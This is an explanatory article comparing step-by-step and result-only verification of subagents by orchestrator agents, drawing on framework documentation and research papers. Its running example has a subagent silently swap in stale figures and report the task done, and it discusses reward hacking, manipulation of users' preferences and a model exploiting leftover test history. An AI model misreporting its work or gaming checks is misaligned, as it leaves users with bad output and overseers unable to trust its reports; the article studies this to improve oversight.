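# Should an orchestrator agent check its subagents step by step or judge only their results?

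## What an orchestrator can see of its subagents' work

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model writes a request to search the web, run a command or edit a file, the software carries out the request, and the model reads the result before it writes the next one. Many developers now arrange such agents in a hierarchy. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the user's request into parts, hands them to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives one reason for this arrangement in its guide *Building Effective AI Agents*. In the company's internal research, multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2 percent on complex tasks that required following several independent directions at once.

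The verifier that judges a subagent's work may be the orchestrator itself, a second model, a test suite or a person. It can do a step check (also called process supervision), which uses the record of how the subagent worked, or an outcome check (outcome supervision), which uses only what the subagent delivered. The choice depends first on what the verifier can see, which in most current frameworks is very little unless a developer arranges for more.

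### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for a two-page market brief on a country's broadband industry. The orchestrator divides the job among three subagents. A downloads the telecoms regulator's table of subscribers by operator, B computes each operator's growth rate, and C writes the text.

Next the orchestrator writes instructions for each of them. In Claude's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications on Claude, a subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation, and the prompt is the only content the orchestrator itself passes down. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* therefore advises developers to include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in the prompt. If the user said ten messages ago to use only this year's figures, and the orchestrator leaves that out, A has no way to find out.

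A then plans, calls a tool, reads the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or hits a stopping condition. The text it writes for itself before each action is its chain of thought. A's trajectory consists of that text, the tool calls, the tool responses and any messages. The file A leaves behind is the artifact, and its last message to the orchestrator is the final report.

Suppose the download fails. The regulator's server returns an error page, and A gets the same page when it tries again. A then searches the web, finds older subscriber numbers in a newspaper article, and enters them in a file under the column names the orchestrator asked for. Its final report says, "I saved the subscriber table as subscribers.csv." B correctly calculates growth rates from the file, and C writes them up clearly. The orchestrator merges the pieces, and the user gets a tidy report based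 on outdated numbers.

Given the information they had, B and C did nothing wrong, which makes this sort of error hard to trace. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways in which cooperating agents can fail. A's run shows two of them, an error spreading from agent to agent and information being lost as agents communicate. If the three parts of the job had been independent, A's mistake would have spoiled only one of them. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *multi agent* guide tells developers to keep dependent steps inside the main agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, however, presents a chain of subagents, each working from the previous one's results, as an ordinary pattern.

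### What comes back by default

In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the SDK built on it, a subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent. Only its final message is returned, so the orchestrator never receives the two error pages or the newspaper article.

The software around the model flags some failures. When an error in the connection to the model cuts a subagent's run short, Claude Code reports the failure, though versions before 2.1.199 could pass on the error text as if it were the subagent's findings. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, recent versions mark the output as partial. Claude Code also scans each final report before the orchestrator reads it, looking for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, because a subagent may have picked up planted instructions from a web page. None of these checks would have caught A, because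 a failed download is just another tool response in A's context, A's run ended normally, and the scan does not test whether a report is true.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two arrangements in the company's Agents SDK by which agent owns the final answer. In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation, so no manager is waiting to judge its result. When the developer instead wraps an agent as a tool, a manager stays in charge and calls the specialist for a bounded job. According to OpenAI's guide to the SDK's tools, the manager then gets the specialist's last message, or whatever a custom extraction function picks out. A developer could write that function to return A's failed requests along with A's cheerful sentence.

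OpenAI's newer Agents API gives each subagent its own context, but the orchestrator and its subagents share one filesystem whenever the task needs files. The orchestrator can therefore check the outcome by opening subscribers.csv and testing it. The live event stream is less useful. It shows the orchestrator creating, messaging and waiting for subagents, but it doesn't include a full transcript, and a completed "wait" action does not mean that the subagent finished its task. Developers can read each subagent's saved history afterwards for the details.

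LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, publishes sample code that runs the subagent and returns the content of its last message. LangChain's *Subagents* lists the full conversation history as an alternative, and warns that subagents commonly do the work with their tools and then leave the results out of their final message. A thin report can therefore hide good work as well as bad. LangGraph also cannot discover a subagent that runs inside a tool function, so its usual command for reading nested state returns nothing for that subagent. To inspect it, the developer has to call the subagent from elsewhere in the program.

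Other frameworks follow the same pattern. In the Java framework Spring AI, the main agent receives essential findings without the intermediate steps (Spring, 2026). In CrewAI, a "crew manager" has the supervising role, according to an audit of four frameworks' documentation from November 2026 in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026). The audit covers who can direct whom, but not what each manager can read.

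Developers keep subagents' contexts separate from the orchestrator's mostly for practical reasons. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a few web searches or log files can fill much of it. LangChain calls this problem "context bloat" and presents subagents as the solution, since the main agent gets only the result, not the dozens of tool calls behind it. Separate contexts also let subagents work in parallel, and let a developer give each one its own instructions and a short list of permitted tools. If the orchestrator read every trajectory in full, its context would take in the material that delegation had kept out, and the developer would pay for more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

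A subagent can have the orchestrator's context without the orchestrator seeing the subagent's work. In Claude Code, a type of subagent called a fork starts with a copy of the orchestrator's entire conversation. In the broadband example, a fork would have had the information that the user wanted this year's figures, but the orchestrator still would not have seen the fork's tool calls. Subagents can also start their own subagents, three layers deep by default in the current SDK, so the summary the orchestrator reads may itself be based on other summaries.

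Claude Code saves the transcript of each subagent's trajectory in its own file and keeps it for 30 days unless the user changes the setting. Developers can check a subagent's steps in any system whose records they can access, but the check has to be built. By default, an orchestrator reads only the final report, so it checks only the outcome, and often weakly.

### Report, artifact, actions, reasoning

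A's run leaves four separate things that a verifier might inspect, and they give away different amounts.

| What the verifier inspects | What it contains in A's run | What the verifier can learn |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Final report | One sentence announcing a saved table | That A presents the job as done |
| Artifact | A file with the right columns and old numbers | That the file opens and has the right shape; with an outside source to compare, that the numbers are stale |
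| Actions | Two requests that returned errors, a web search, a visit to a newspaper site, a file write | That no data came from the regulator |
| Chain of thought | A remark that the article's figures are close enough | Why A changed the source |

A subagent's final report is separate from the artifact it describes, and calling both "the result", as people often do, causes confusion. An orchestrator that reads A's sentence and moves on has accepted a claim without testing it. To test it, the orchestrator can open the file, count the operators and compare the total with a figure the regulator has published elsewhere. Both are outcome checks, but only the comparison could expose A. A course at UT Austin teaches the same habit of checking the artifact in code review, where a fresh instance of Claude starts from the list of changed lines and, as the lecture slides put it, "not the builder's story".

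How much an artifact test can catch depends on what the test compares. A's file would pass a check that subscribers.csv exists, a check of its column names, and a check that every growth rate B derives from it falls in a plausible range. Some assignments have no artifact apart from the report. If the orchestrator had asked A how many operators hold a licence, the answer would be a sentence in the final message, and the orchestrator would have to test it against the regulator's register.

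A trajectory contains both actions and chain of thought. The surrounding software logs the tool calls and responses, so A cannot easily make a failed request look like a successful one. The model writes the chain of thought itself, and may leave out what drove its choice. The chain of thought can still be the most revealing part of the record, as it is here, where A more or less admits what it did. A verifier that reads only the actions will know that A used a newspaper, but not whether A misread its instructions or knowingly settled for a substitute. That distinction hardly matters to the decision not to use this file, but it might matter when deciding whether to give A another job.

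A subagent that stays silent about a broken tool, as A did, need not have set out to deceive anyone.

### What counts as a step

"Check every step" sounds like a definite instruction, but people use the word "step" for units of very different sizes:

- A line of reasoning, such as A's remark that the article's figures are close enough. A single run may contain hundreds of these.
- A tool call together with its response. A's run has six: two failed requests, a search, a page visit, a file write and, say, a quick look at the finished file.
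- A subagent's whole turn, from instructions to final report. The market brief has three.
- A round of the whole system, in which the orchestrator delegates, the subagents return, and the orchestrator decides what to do next.

Whether a check counts as a step check or an outcome check depends on how large a unit of work counts as a step. Suppose the orchestrator tests subagent A's file, subscribers.csv, before it lets subagent B start. For the whole project, this is a check on an intermediate step. For A, it is an outcome check, because the test doesn't use A's trajectory. The terms are clearer if they are defined at the level of the subagent. A step check then looks at some part of a subagent's trajectory, while an outcome check looks only at its artifact or final report. By this definition, testing A's file before B starts is an outcome check carried out early enough to be useful.

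Findings about steps of one of these sizes don't automatically apply to steps of another. An experiment in which a model grades single lines of a mathematical solution measures how well it judges reasoning that is complete on the page. A tool call is harder to judge from the call alone. A's visit to the newspaper site was sensible as background research, and it became a fault only when A put the newspaper's numbers into a file meant for the regulator's data.

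### Checking a run and scoring a model

A verifier's verdict can decide what happens to a piece of work, or it can change the model that produced it.

While a system is in use, the orchestrator can use the verdict to stop a subagent, have it try again, or choose among several attempts. Current frameworks provide the components for this. OpenAI gives the coordinating agent tools to message and interrupt its subagents. In Claude Code, a subagent treats a message from the agent that launched it as normal direction, so the orchestrator can correct it partway through. A developer can also attach a script that runs whenever a subagent finishes. Anthropic's example closes a database connection, but the script could also test a file.

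The timing of a check matters as well as what the verifier reads. A step check during the run could have stopped A at the second error page. A step check on the saved transcript would have found the same evidence later, which is soon enough for a data file but too late if the subagent has already sent an email. A status query alone reveals little. In LangChain's pattern for background jobs, it returns "pending", "running", "completed" or "failed", and it would have returned "completed" for A's job.

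Resuming a finished subagent is a halfway option. A resumed Claude subagent keeps its full history, including earlier tool calls and results, so the orchestrator could ask A where the numbers came from, and A would still have both error pages in its context. The orchestrator would get another report, not the record itself, but a specific question is harder to answer with just "I saved the table".

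In training, developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer is often another model. An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer, while a process reward model scores the intermediate steps. Either can also be used at run time, for instance to rank five attempts at the same table so that the orchestrator keeps the best one. This is partly why discussions move so easily from training to use.

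A mistake has different consequences in use and in training, though. If a verifier passes A's file in use, one user gets one bad market brief. If a scorer rewards the same file in training, it strengthens the model's habit of substituting a convenient source without saying so, and that habit can appear in later tasks unrelated to broadband. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure but fails its purpose. So evidence that step scores produce better models does not by itself show that an orchestrator should read trajectories, nor does evidence that run-time step checks catch more faults show that anyone should train on them.

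### Misses and false alarms

Any verifier can make two kinds of error. It can pass faulty work (a miss), as an orchestrator does when it accepts A's stale file, or reject sound work (a false alarm). Suppose the regulator's server had failed once and then delivered the right table on the second request. A step check that rejects any run with an error page would throw out a correct file. Outcome checks raise false alarms too. A test that expects 48 operators will reject a correct table in the year that two of them merge.

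Judging a verifier requires both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose A does its job 100 times and produces a faulty file in 10 of them. The verifier rejects 7 of the 10 faulty files and 9 of the 90 sound ones, so its miss rate is 30 percent and its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Of the 16 files it rejects, 9 are sound. When faults are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can mean that most rejections are mistaken, and each mistaken rejection causes an unnecessary second run. Making the verifier more lenient reduces these reruns but lets more faulty files through.

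A verifier may also make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. Krishnamaneni models this mathematically, without live agents, for nine workers voting on a yes-or-no question. Each worker errs 20 percent of the time in ordinary cases, and 80 percent of the time in the one case out of ten where the shared evidence is misleading. The majority is then wrong in 11.57 percent of all cases. Replacing every majority verdict with that of a verifier that errs 2 percent of the time, whatever the evidence, lowers the error rate to 2 percent. But if the misleading evidence always fools the verifier too, the error rate is 0.9 × 2 percent plus 0.1 × 100 percent, or 11.8 percent, slightly worse than with no checking. In the market brief, this would happen if the verifier looked up A's numbers, found the same newspaper article, and approved the file.

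## The case for checking every step

Supporters of step checks argue that the market brief went wrong long before the user saw it. They think the orchestrator should have stepped in when subagent A got its second error page, before B and C relied on A's file.

### Errors that travel downstream

A long chain of steps that build on each other is much less reliable than any single step. If a job takes 20 steps, each step goes right 95 percent of the time, and any bad step ruins the result, the job succeeds only about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If a verifier catches 70 percent of the bad steps and has the agent redo them correctly, the failure rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, and the job succeeds about 74 percent of the time. In real workflows, errors aren't independent and agents sometimes repair their own mistakes. The calculation also ignores false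 alarms and the time and compute that checking takes, but it shows why people who build long workflows worry about small error rates.

*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which each agent does one piece of arithmetic. Ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The agent doing the first subtraction answers that 5 eggs are left after breakfast instead of 13, and the two agents that depend on its number fail as well. That failure is at least visible, whereas in the market brief B's growth rates looked normal, so nothing downstream gave the orchestrator a reason to go back to A.

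*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports human experts' labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, 62.6 percent of the steps in failed runs were wrong, against 12.4 percent in successful runs. The labelling rule inflates that gap, because it marks every later step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error. The figures therefore don't show whether failed runs contained many independent mistakes or one early mistake that affected many later steps. But a significant share of first errors on GAIA came at the first step, often because the agent wrote an invalid tool call, and a check there would save the most work.

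### Finding the faulty part

If the orchestrator checks only the finished brief and finds an error, it can't tell which of the three parts to trust. Checking each step would show that subagent B miscalculated, so the orchestrator could keep subagent A's file and rerun only B and C.

The same argument applies to training. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most of a model's solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking another solution wrong adds little information. Step labels show how many of the opening steps were correct and where the first error occurs. Researchers call working out which step caused the failure credit assignment.

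How much this helps depends on whether the verifier blames the right step. If it blames B for A's mistake, B will redo its calculation on the same bad file. Sung and colleagues trained a classifier that detected failed agents with about 88 percent accuracy on average across four sets of simple reasoning tasks. For the largest set, however, they kept only the 973 of 1,975 pieces of work on which all three human annotators agreed, which probably removed many of the harder cases. Finding where a run went wrong is also harder than noticing that it did. Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges of longer agent runs. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly, but it correctly located the first error, or reported that there was none, in only 65.8 percent of runs.

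### Actions that cannot be undone

Fan and colleagues argue that checking individual steps matters more for tool use than for mathematics, partly because an agent often can't undo its mistakes. It may have emailed the wrong figures to a client or deleted an essential file, whereas a model that makes a mistake in algebra can try again.

This argument supports checking an action before it happens, but not reading the transcript afterwards. It also doesn't justify checking every step. A's web search and its visit to the newspaper site changed nothing outside its own context, so a developer who accepts the argument could still check only the few tool calls with lasting effects.

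Checking a step before it runs is also harder than the test Fan and colleagues set, because their judges could see the whole run when they labelled each step. The value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only from how the agent uses it later, and a verifier that has to approve or block the next tool call doesn't have that information.

### Right answers from wrong work

An outcome check can pass an answer that the agent reached by bad reasoning or luck. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. This gave the right answer, 12, with an explanation that a pupil could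 learn nothing from.

The DeepMind team measured how often this happens under different kinds of training. They trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team trained it on those that reached the right number, regardless of the working, over several rounds. For the process version, they trained the model on complete solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave its most common answer. Human raters then checked the working for wrong steps in 200 correctly answered problems per model.

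| Training, and how the team chose the answer | Final answer wrong | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Outcome, most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process, most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome, chosen with an outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process, chosen with an outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process, chosen with a process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

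The two training methods produced about equally accurate answers, and the outcome version needed far less human writing. They differed in their reasoning, but the reasoning figures are noisy. Depending on whether both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, the 19.8 percent could range from 7.9 to 31.7 percent, and the 11.4 percent from 4.8 to 18.0 percent.

The last two rows complicate the case for step labels. An outcome reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, reduced faulty reasoning almost as much as a process reward model trained on human step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for such a model than computing the answer, and they warn that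 this may be specific to mathematics. In early experiments, choosing the best continuation after every step gave slightly more wrong answers than choosing among complete solutions.

Agents also reach right answers after taking wrong steps. In the successful runs that Fan and colleagues labelled, 3.8 to 14.0 percent of steps were wrong, depending on the type of task. These errors may not matter when an orchestrator needs a single answer and has a good test for it. They do matter if the outcome test is weak, or if the orchestrator will use the run to decide whether to give the same subagent a harder job.

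### The safety version

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning tasks such as literature reviews, extended the case for checking steps to the safety of advanced AI. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust the whole system until it scores well on an overall measure, and its parts needn't mean anything on their own. At the other, people understand what each part does and trust the result because of how the parts fit together. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in this second way. They had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

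Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising AI systems mostly by their process rather than their outcomes. First, for many important tasks the outcome arrives too late or never. Nobody can train a system to make 30-year policy forecasts by waiting 30 years for each score. Second, a capable system trained on outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game the measure. For example, if developers train an AI business adviser on the company's returns, they reward anything that raises the reported figures. They could instead train it to suggest trades, products and hiring decisions that a well-informed human supervisor would approve in advance. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that a system might avoid the gaming problem altogether if people understand the role of every component, which they call "safety by construction".

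Uesato and colleagues explain that if developers reward an assistant for the total satisfaction its users report over many months, the assistant can raise its score by steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If raters instead score each action by itself, a later change in the users' preferences doesn't raise the score of the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour the manipulation. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, later took up the idea as "process-based supervision", and according to *Thoughts on process based supervision* it is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

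Checking every step depends on breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense independently, which is also an orchestrator's job, and on an evaluator who can tell a good step from one that only looks good before seeing what follows. Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that past results count against their position. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end did much better than systems with carefully designed parts, and replaced them.

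The argument is mainly about training, although an orchestrator applies some of the same pressure whenever it picks the best-looking of many attempts. Scoring a model's written reasoning during training also risks teaching the model to write reasoning that looks good to the scorer.

### Step labels on a large scale

Six months after Uesato's team reported little difference in final answers, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a large difference. They used models built on GPT-4 and MATH, a dataset of much harder, competition-style problems. Human labellers marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first wrong step. The resulting PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more informative, the team mostly showed the labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but the current reward model rated highly.

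The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied those probabilities to score the solution. A three-step solution with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4 scores 0.34, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. A fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model picked one for each problem. Its choice was right 78.2 percent of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of solutions grew.

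Those two reward models had learned from different data, so comparing them didn't isolate the effect of the label type. The team therefore used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, changing only the type of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Outcome labels that rejected right answers with wrong working also led to better results than labels based only on the final answer. On recent science and mathematics exam questions that the models could not have seen in training, choosing solutions with the process reward model got 72.9 percent right, against 63.8 percent with the outcome model and 61.3 percent when taking the most common answer.

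Lightman and colleagues think the earlier result is consistent with theirs. Uesato's team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and in the OpenAI experiments, too, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. The advantage of process supervision appeared at larger scale. However, Lightman's team tested the selection of finished solutions and did not interrupt any solution halfway. They also said it was unknown how far the result would apply beyond mathematics.

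### From mathematics to tools

Since then, researchers have looked for cheaper ways to label steps, as *LeanPRM* (2026) describes. A system called Math-Shepherd introduced a popular method that has a model continue many times from a given step and rates the step by how often those continuations reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to produce labels for training a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

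A web search can't be marked right or wrong as a line of algebra can, so *AgentPRM* (2025) scores an agent's steps by "promise", the chance that a step leads towards the goal, and "progress", which takes into account how each step depends on the ones before it. Promise comes from Q(s, a), the standard reinforcement learning term for the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) likewise estimates a step's reward by running the agent onwards from it. Agents with 3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed much larger GPT-4o baselines on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

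Step scores of this sort have the same weaknesses as the outcome test they are based on. If the test for subscribers.csv checks only column names, copying numbers from a newspaper scores high because it usually leads to a file that passes. Only a label based on whether the step itself was correct would count against the copying.

Judges trained for mathematics mostly don't carry over to agents. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 test cases, each with the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. Four process reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49.2 and 52.8 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. In one case, the wrong action was a copy command that matched the user's intention but broke the tool's rule that both locations had to be inside the current folder. Training on mathematics doesn't prepare a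 judge to catch that kind of error. Li and colleagues also used models that scored below 50 percent to choose among eight attempts at a task, and the results were often worse than with no judge.

Three commercial general-purpose models did much better, scoring 73 to 75 percent, while open-source ones scored 43 to 63 percent. A small model that Li and colleagues trained specifically on tool use reached 78.6 percent. Its lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the four sources of test cases. The commercial models did worse than chance on BFCL, and Li and colleagues had drawn part of their training data from it. Without BFCL, the small model averages 76.0 percent, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average close to 85 percent. Both this benchmark and AgentProcessBench predate the current generation of models, and stronger models generally did better on both, so today's figures are probably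 higher.

Some steps are reasonable but achieve nothing, such as trying a valid address that returns an error, and Fan and colleagues needed a neutral label for them. By their rules, A's first failed download is neutral, repeating the same request unchanged is arguably wrong, and putting the newspaper's figures in the file is clearly wrong. Judges found neutral steps the hardest to label and often called them correct. Run length also causes a problem, because Lightman's method multiplies the step scores and so suits solutions of similar length better than agent runs. With a probability of 0.98 per step, a 5-step run scores 0.90 and a 50-step run 0.36, even if both are sound.

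Some evidence suggests that step information still helps agents when a verifier adds it to an outcome check. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at GAIA questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, the chosen answer was right 56.6 percent of the time when selected by predicted success alone and 54.7 percent when selected by the share of good steps. Filtering by predicted success and then using step scores to choose among the remaining attempts raised this to 64.2 percent. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the same combination gained only 1.9 points over predicted success alone. The MAS-ProVe experiments test whether step checks also help when several agents work together.

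Checking every step may help even more outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues note that in a maths problem, bad working usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on answers indirectly improves the working. In other tasks, bad conduct can help an agent score well, as it did when A filled an empty table with the wrong numbers. They conclude that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest.

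### Gates between agents

Some recent systems only pass on work that has passed a check. In Xu and Tai (2026), *Meta-Agent*, one agent designs a team of others for each task. It draws a graph of which agents depend on which, and gives each agent a contract that specifies its inputs, its outputs and the criteria its work must meet. The system tests the agents before they start. During the run, a verifier checks each output against its criteria before any other agent can use it.

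When an output fails, the system sorts the failure into one of three types, each with its own remedy. Applied to the market brief, they would work like this:

- Local: B had a good file but miscalculated, so B tries again with the verifier's comments.
- Upstream: B's growth rates fail because A's numbers are stale, so A reruns first and then B.
- Structural: the regulator doesn't publish the table at all, so the system redraws that part of the plan.

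Such a gate is only an early outcome check on each agent, because the verifier doesn't read the agent's trajectory. It would have caught A only if A's contract had named the regulator as the source and the verifier could confirm that A had used it.

Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 percent across six benchmarks, against 80.3 percent for AFlow, an earlier system that also designs workflows automatically. Both ran on GPT-4o mini. Nearly all of the gain comes from MATH, where Meta-Agent led by 13.4 points. On the other five benchmarks, Meta-Agent averaged 85.3 percent and AFlow 85.1, and AFlow led on one of them, HotpotQA, by 4 points. Xu and Tai also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing verification lowered the score on DROP, a reading test, by 7.1 points, more than removing any other part did. But that experiment covered only the phase before the run, when the system tests its newly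 written agents, so it doesn't show how much the gates between agents contribute. All the scores come from single runs.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) borrows the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each level of a design with its own test. One verifier compares each step's result with its intended result, another compares the combined results with the plan, and a third compares the answer with the original request. When a verifier rejects something, the agent redoes only the matching level. After a fixed number of rejections, it stops and tells the orchestrator which level failed. The checks are ordinary program rules, which the paper calls gates, wherever possible, and a language model judges only what the rules can't settle.

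In a pilot with a small 8-billion-parameter model and questions that require four linked facts, two versions without verification gave no answers in ten attempts. They repeated tool calls until they hit a limit. A version with verification gates answered in eight attempts and declined to answer in the other two. The gates produced eight of the nine corrections in the study without extra model calls.

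These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The ten attempts were five questions run twice, and the verified version behaved identically both times, so it answered four questions out of five. It also had a rule against repeating the same action, which might have prevented the endless loops without any check on quality. It treated each question as a single task, so its gates mostly tested answers. When Afoud and Wu added a planner that split the question into parts, as an orchestrator does, the system produced an answer in one attempt out of ten.

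One of those failures shows what checking each part separately can miss. The question began with the birthplace of Ignacio Esparza, which the agent correctly found to be Guadalajara, Mexico. The next part should have led towards a navigator, but the agent returned the wrong man. It then searched for an explorer of the "region" named in that result, although the result was a person, and returned James Cook. Each result was a plausible answer of the right type and appeared in a source, so each passed its check. A rule comparing what one part delivered with what the next part expected would have caught the mismatch, but that rule belongs to the middle verifier, which Afoud and Wu have not yet built.

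## The case for judging only results

Someone who would judge only results can agree that the market brief went wrong at subagent A's second error page and still think the orchestrator doesn't need to read A's transcript. The orchestrator could have rejected the file just by comparing its total with the regulator's published figure, without deciding whether visiting a newspaper site was a mistake. On this view, the remedy is to test the file more rigorously.

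### More than one good route

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a common instinct to test agents by checking that they made certain tool calls in a certain order. Anthropic found such tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated. It says it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". Suppose a developer requires A to download the table from the regulator's website. If A gets the same table through the regulator's data service, the rule rejects a correct file. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns against enforcing a fixed tool sequence on complex tasks. It suggests having a model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely, which still requires looking at the steps.

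Anthropic also says tests should check the actual outcome, not just the agent's final report. When an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", the test should check whether the database contains a reservation. For tasks with several parts, the company recommends partial credit, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

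Anthropic's own examples also check some of the path. Its sample test for a refund agent looks for a refund marked as processed, but also requires a call to the tool that verifies the customer's identity, because the refund record would look the same if the agent had skipped that step. Anthropic also reads transcripts regularly to check that its tests work. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history of code changes left over from earlier attempts, which the finished code might not have shown. The advice also concerns tests during development, when a bad run harms nobody and people have time to read transcripts afterwards.

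Tests of results can also fail good work. In a simulated flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution, but it failed because that solution didn't match the test's answer. The same model first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95 percent. A grader that is too strict about rounding is fairly easy to fix, though, because the developer only has to widen the tolerance once for all later runs.

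An orchestrator that can reliably test results can also make up for unreliable subagents. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time, so three attempts all succeed only about 42 percent of the time. But at least one succeeds about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³), and one is enough if the orchestrator can recognise it. This assumes the attempts fail independently, which they don't if, for example, the regulator's server is down and all three probably fail.

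### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

The best-known practical evidence for judging only results comes from training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, and a simple rule checked whether the answer was right. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on prepared test cases. A second reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers, but nothing scored its content.

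R1-Zero learned by comparing a group of attempts at the same problem. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each result applies to the whole attempt, so training also reinforces any wrong turn inside a successful one. But over many problems, wrong turns should appear more often in failures than in successes.

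This was enough to raise R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The model also began to re-examine its earlier steps and try alternatives, which nobody had rewarded directly. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company began training the full R1 model on thousands of readable examples.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which score individual steps, early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists the team's reasons for abandoning them. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a process reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the model complicates the whole process. The team also gave up on a search method guided by a model that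 scored partial answers, because that model was hard to train.

Only the first two of these reasons are about steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the risk of reward hacking as a reason for using no neural reward model for R1-Zero, whether it scores steps or outcomes. DeepSeek was partly choosing fixed rules over learned judges, and fixed rules are much easier to write for final answers. The risk of reward hacking also helps explain why DeepSeek's experience differed from that of Lightman and colleagues, who got large gains from step labels. Their process reward model picked among solutions from a fixed model, while R1-Zero trained against its reward for thousands of updates, which gives a model far more opportunity to exploit a judge's errors.

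### What a theorem says about step labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under one condition, training on outcomes needs only modestly more data than training on step labels, even though step labels seem to carry much more information than a single score at the end.

In this setting, an agent takes H steps. At each step it chooses an action in its current state, and a fixed but unknown reward function scores that choice. Process data record the score of every step, while outcome data record only the total. The data come from runs of an old policy (a rule for choosing actions), and the goal is to estimate how well other policies would do.

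To use outcome data, the learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the function whose step scores add up most closely to the recorded totals, uses it to fill in the missing step scores, and passes them to any algorithm designed for process data.

Errors can cancel. The chosen function might score a web search 0.3 too high and a file write 0.3 too low, and still give the right total for every recorded run that contains both. It would then overrate a new policy that searches and never writes.

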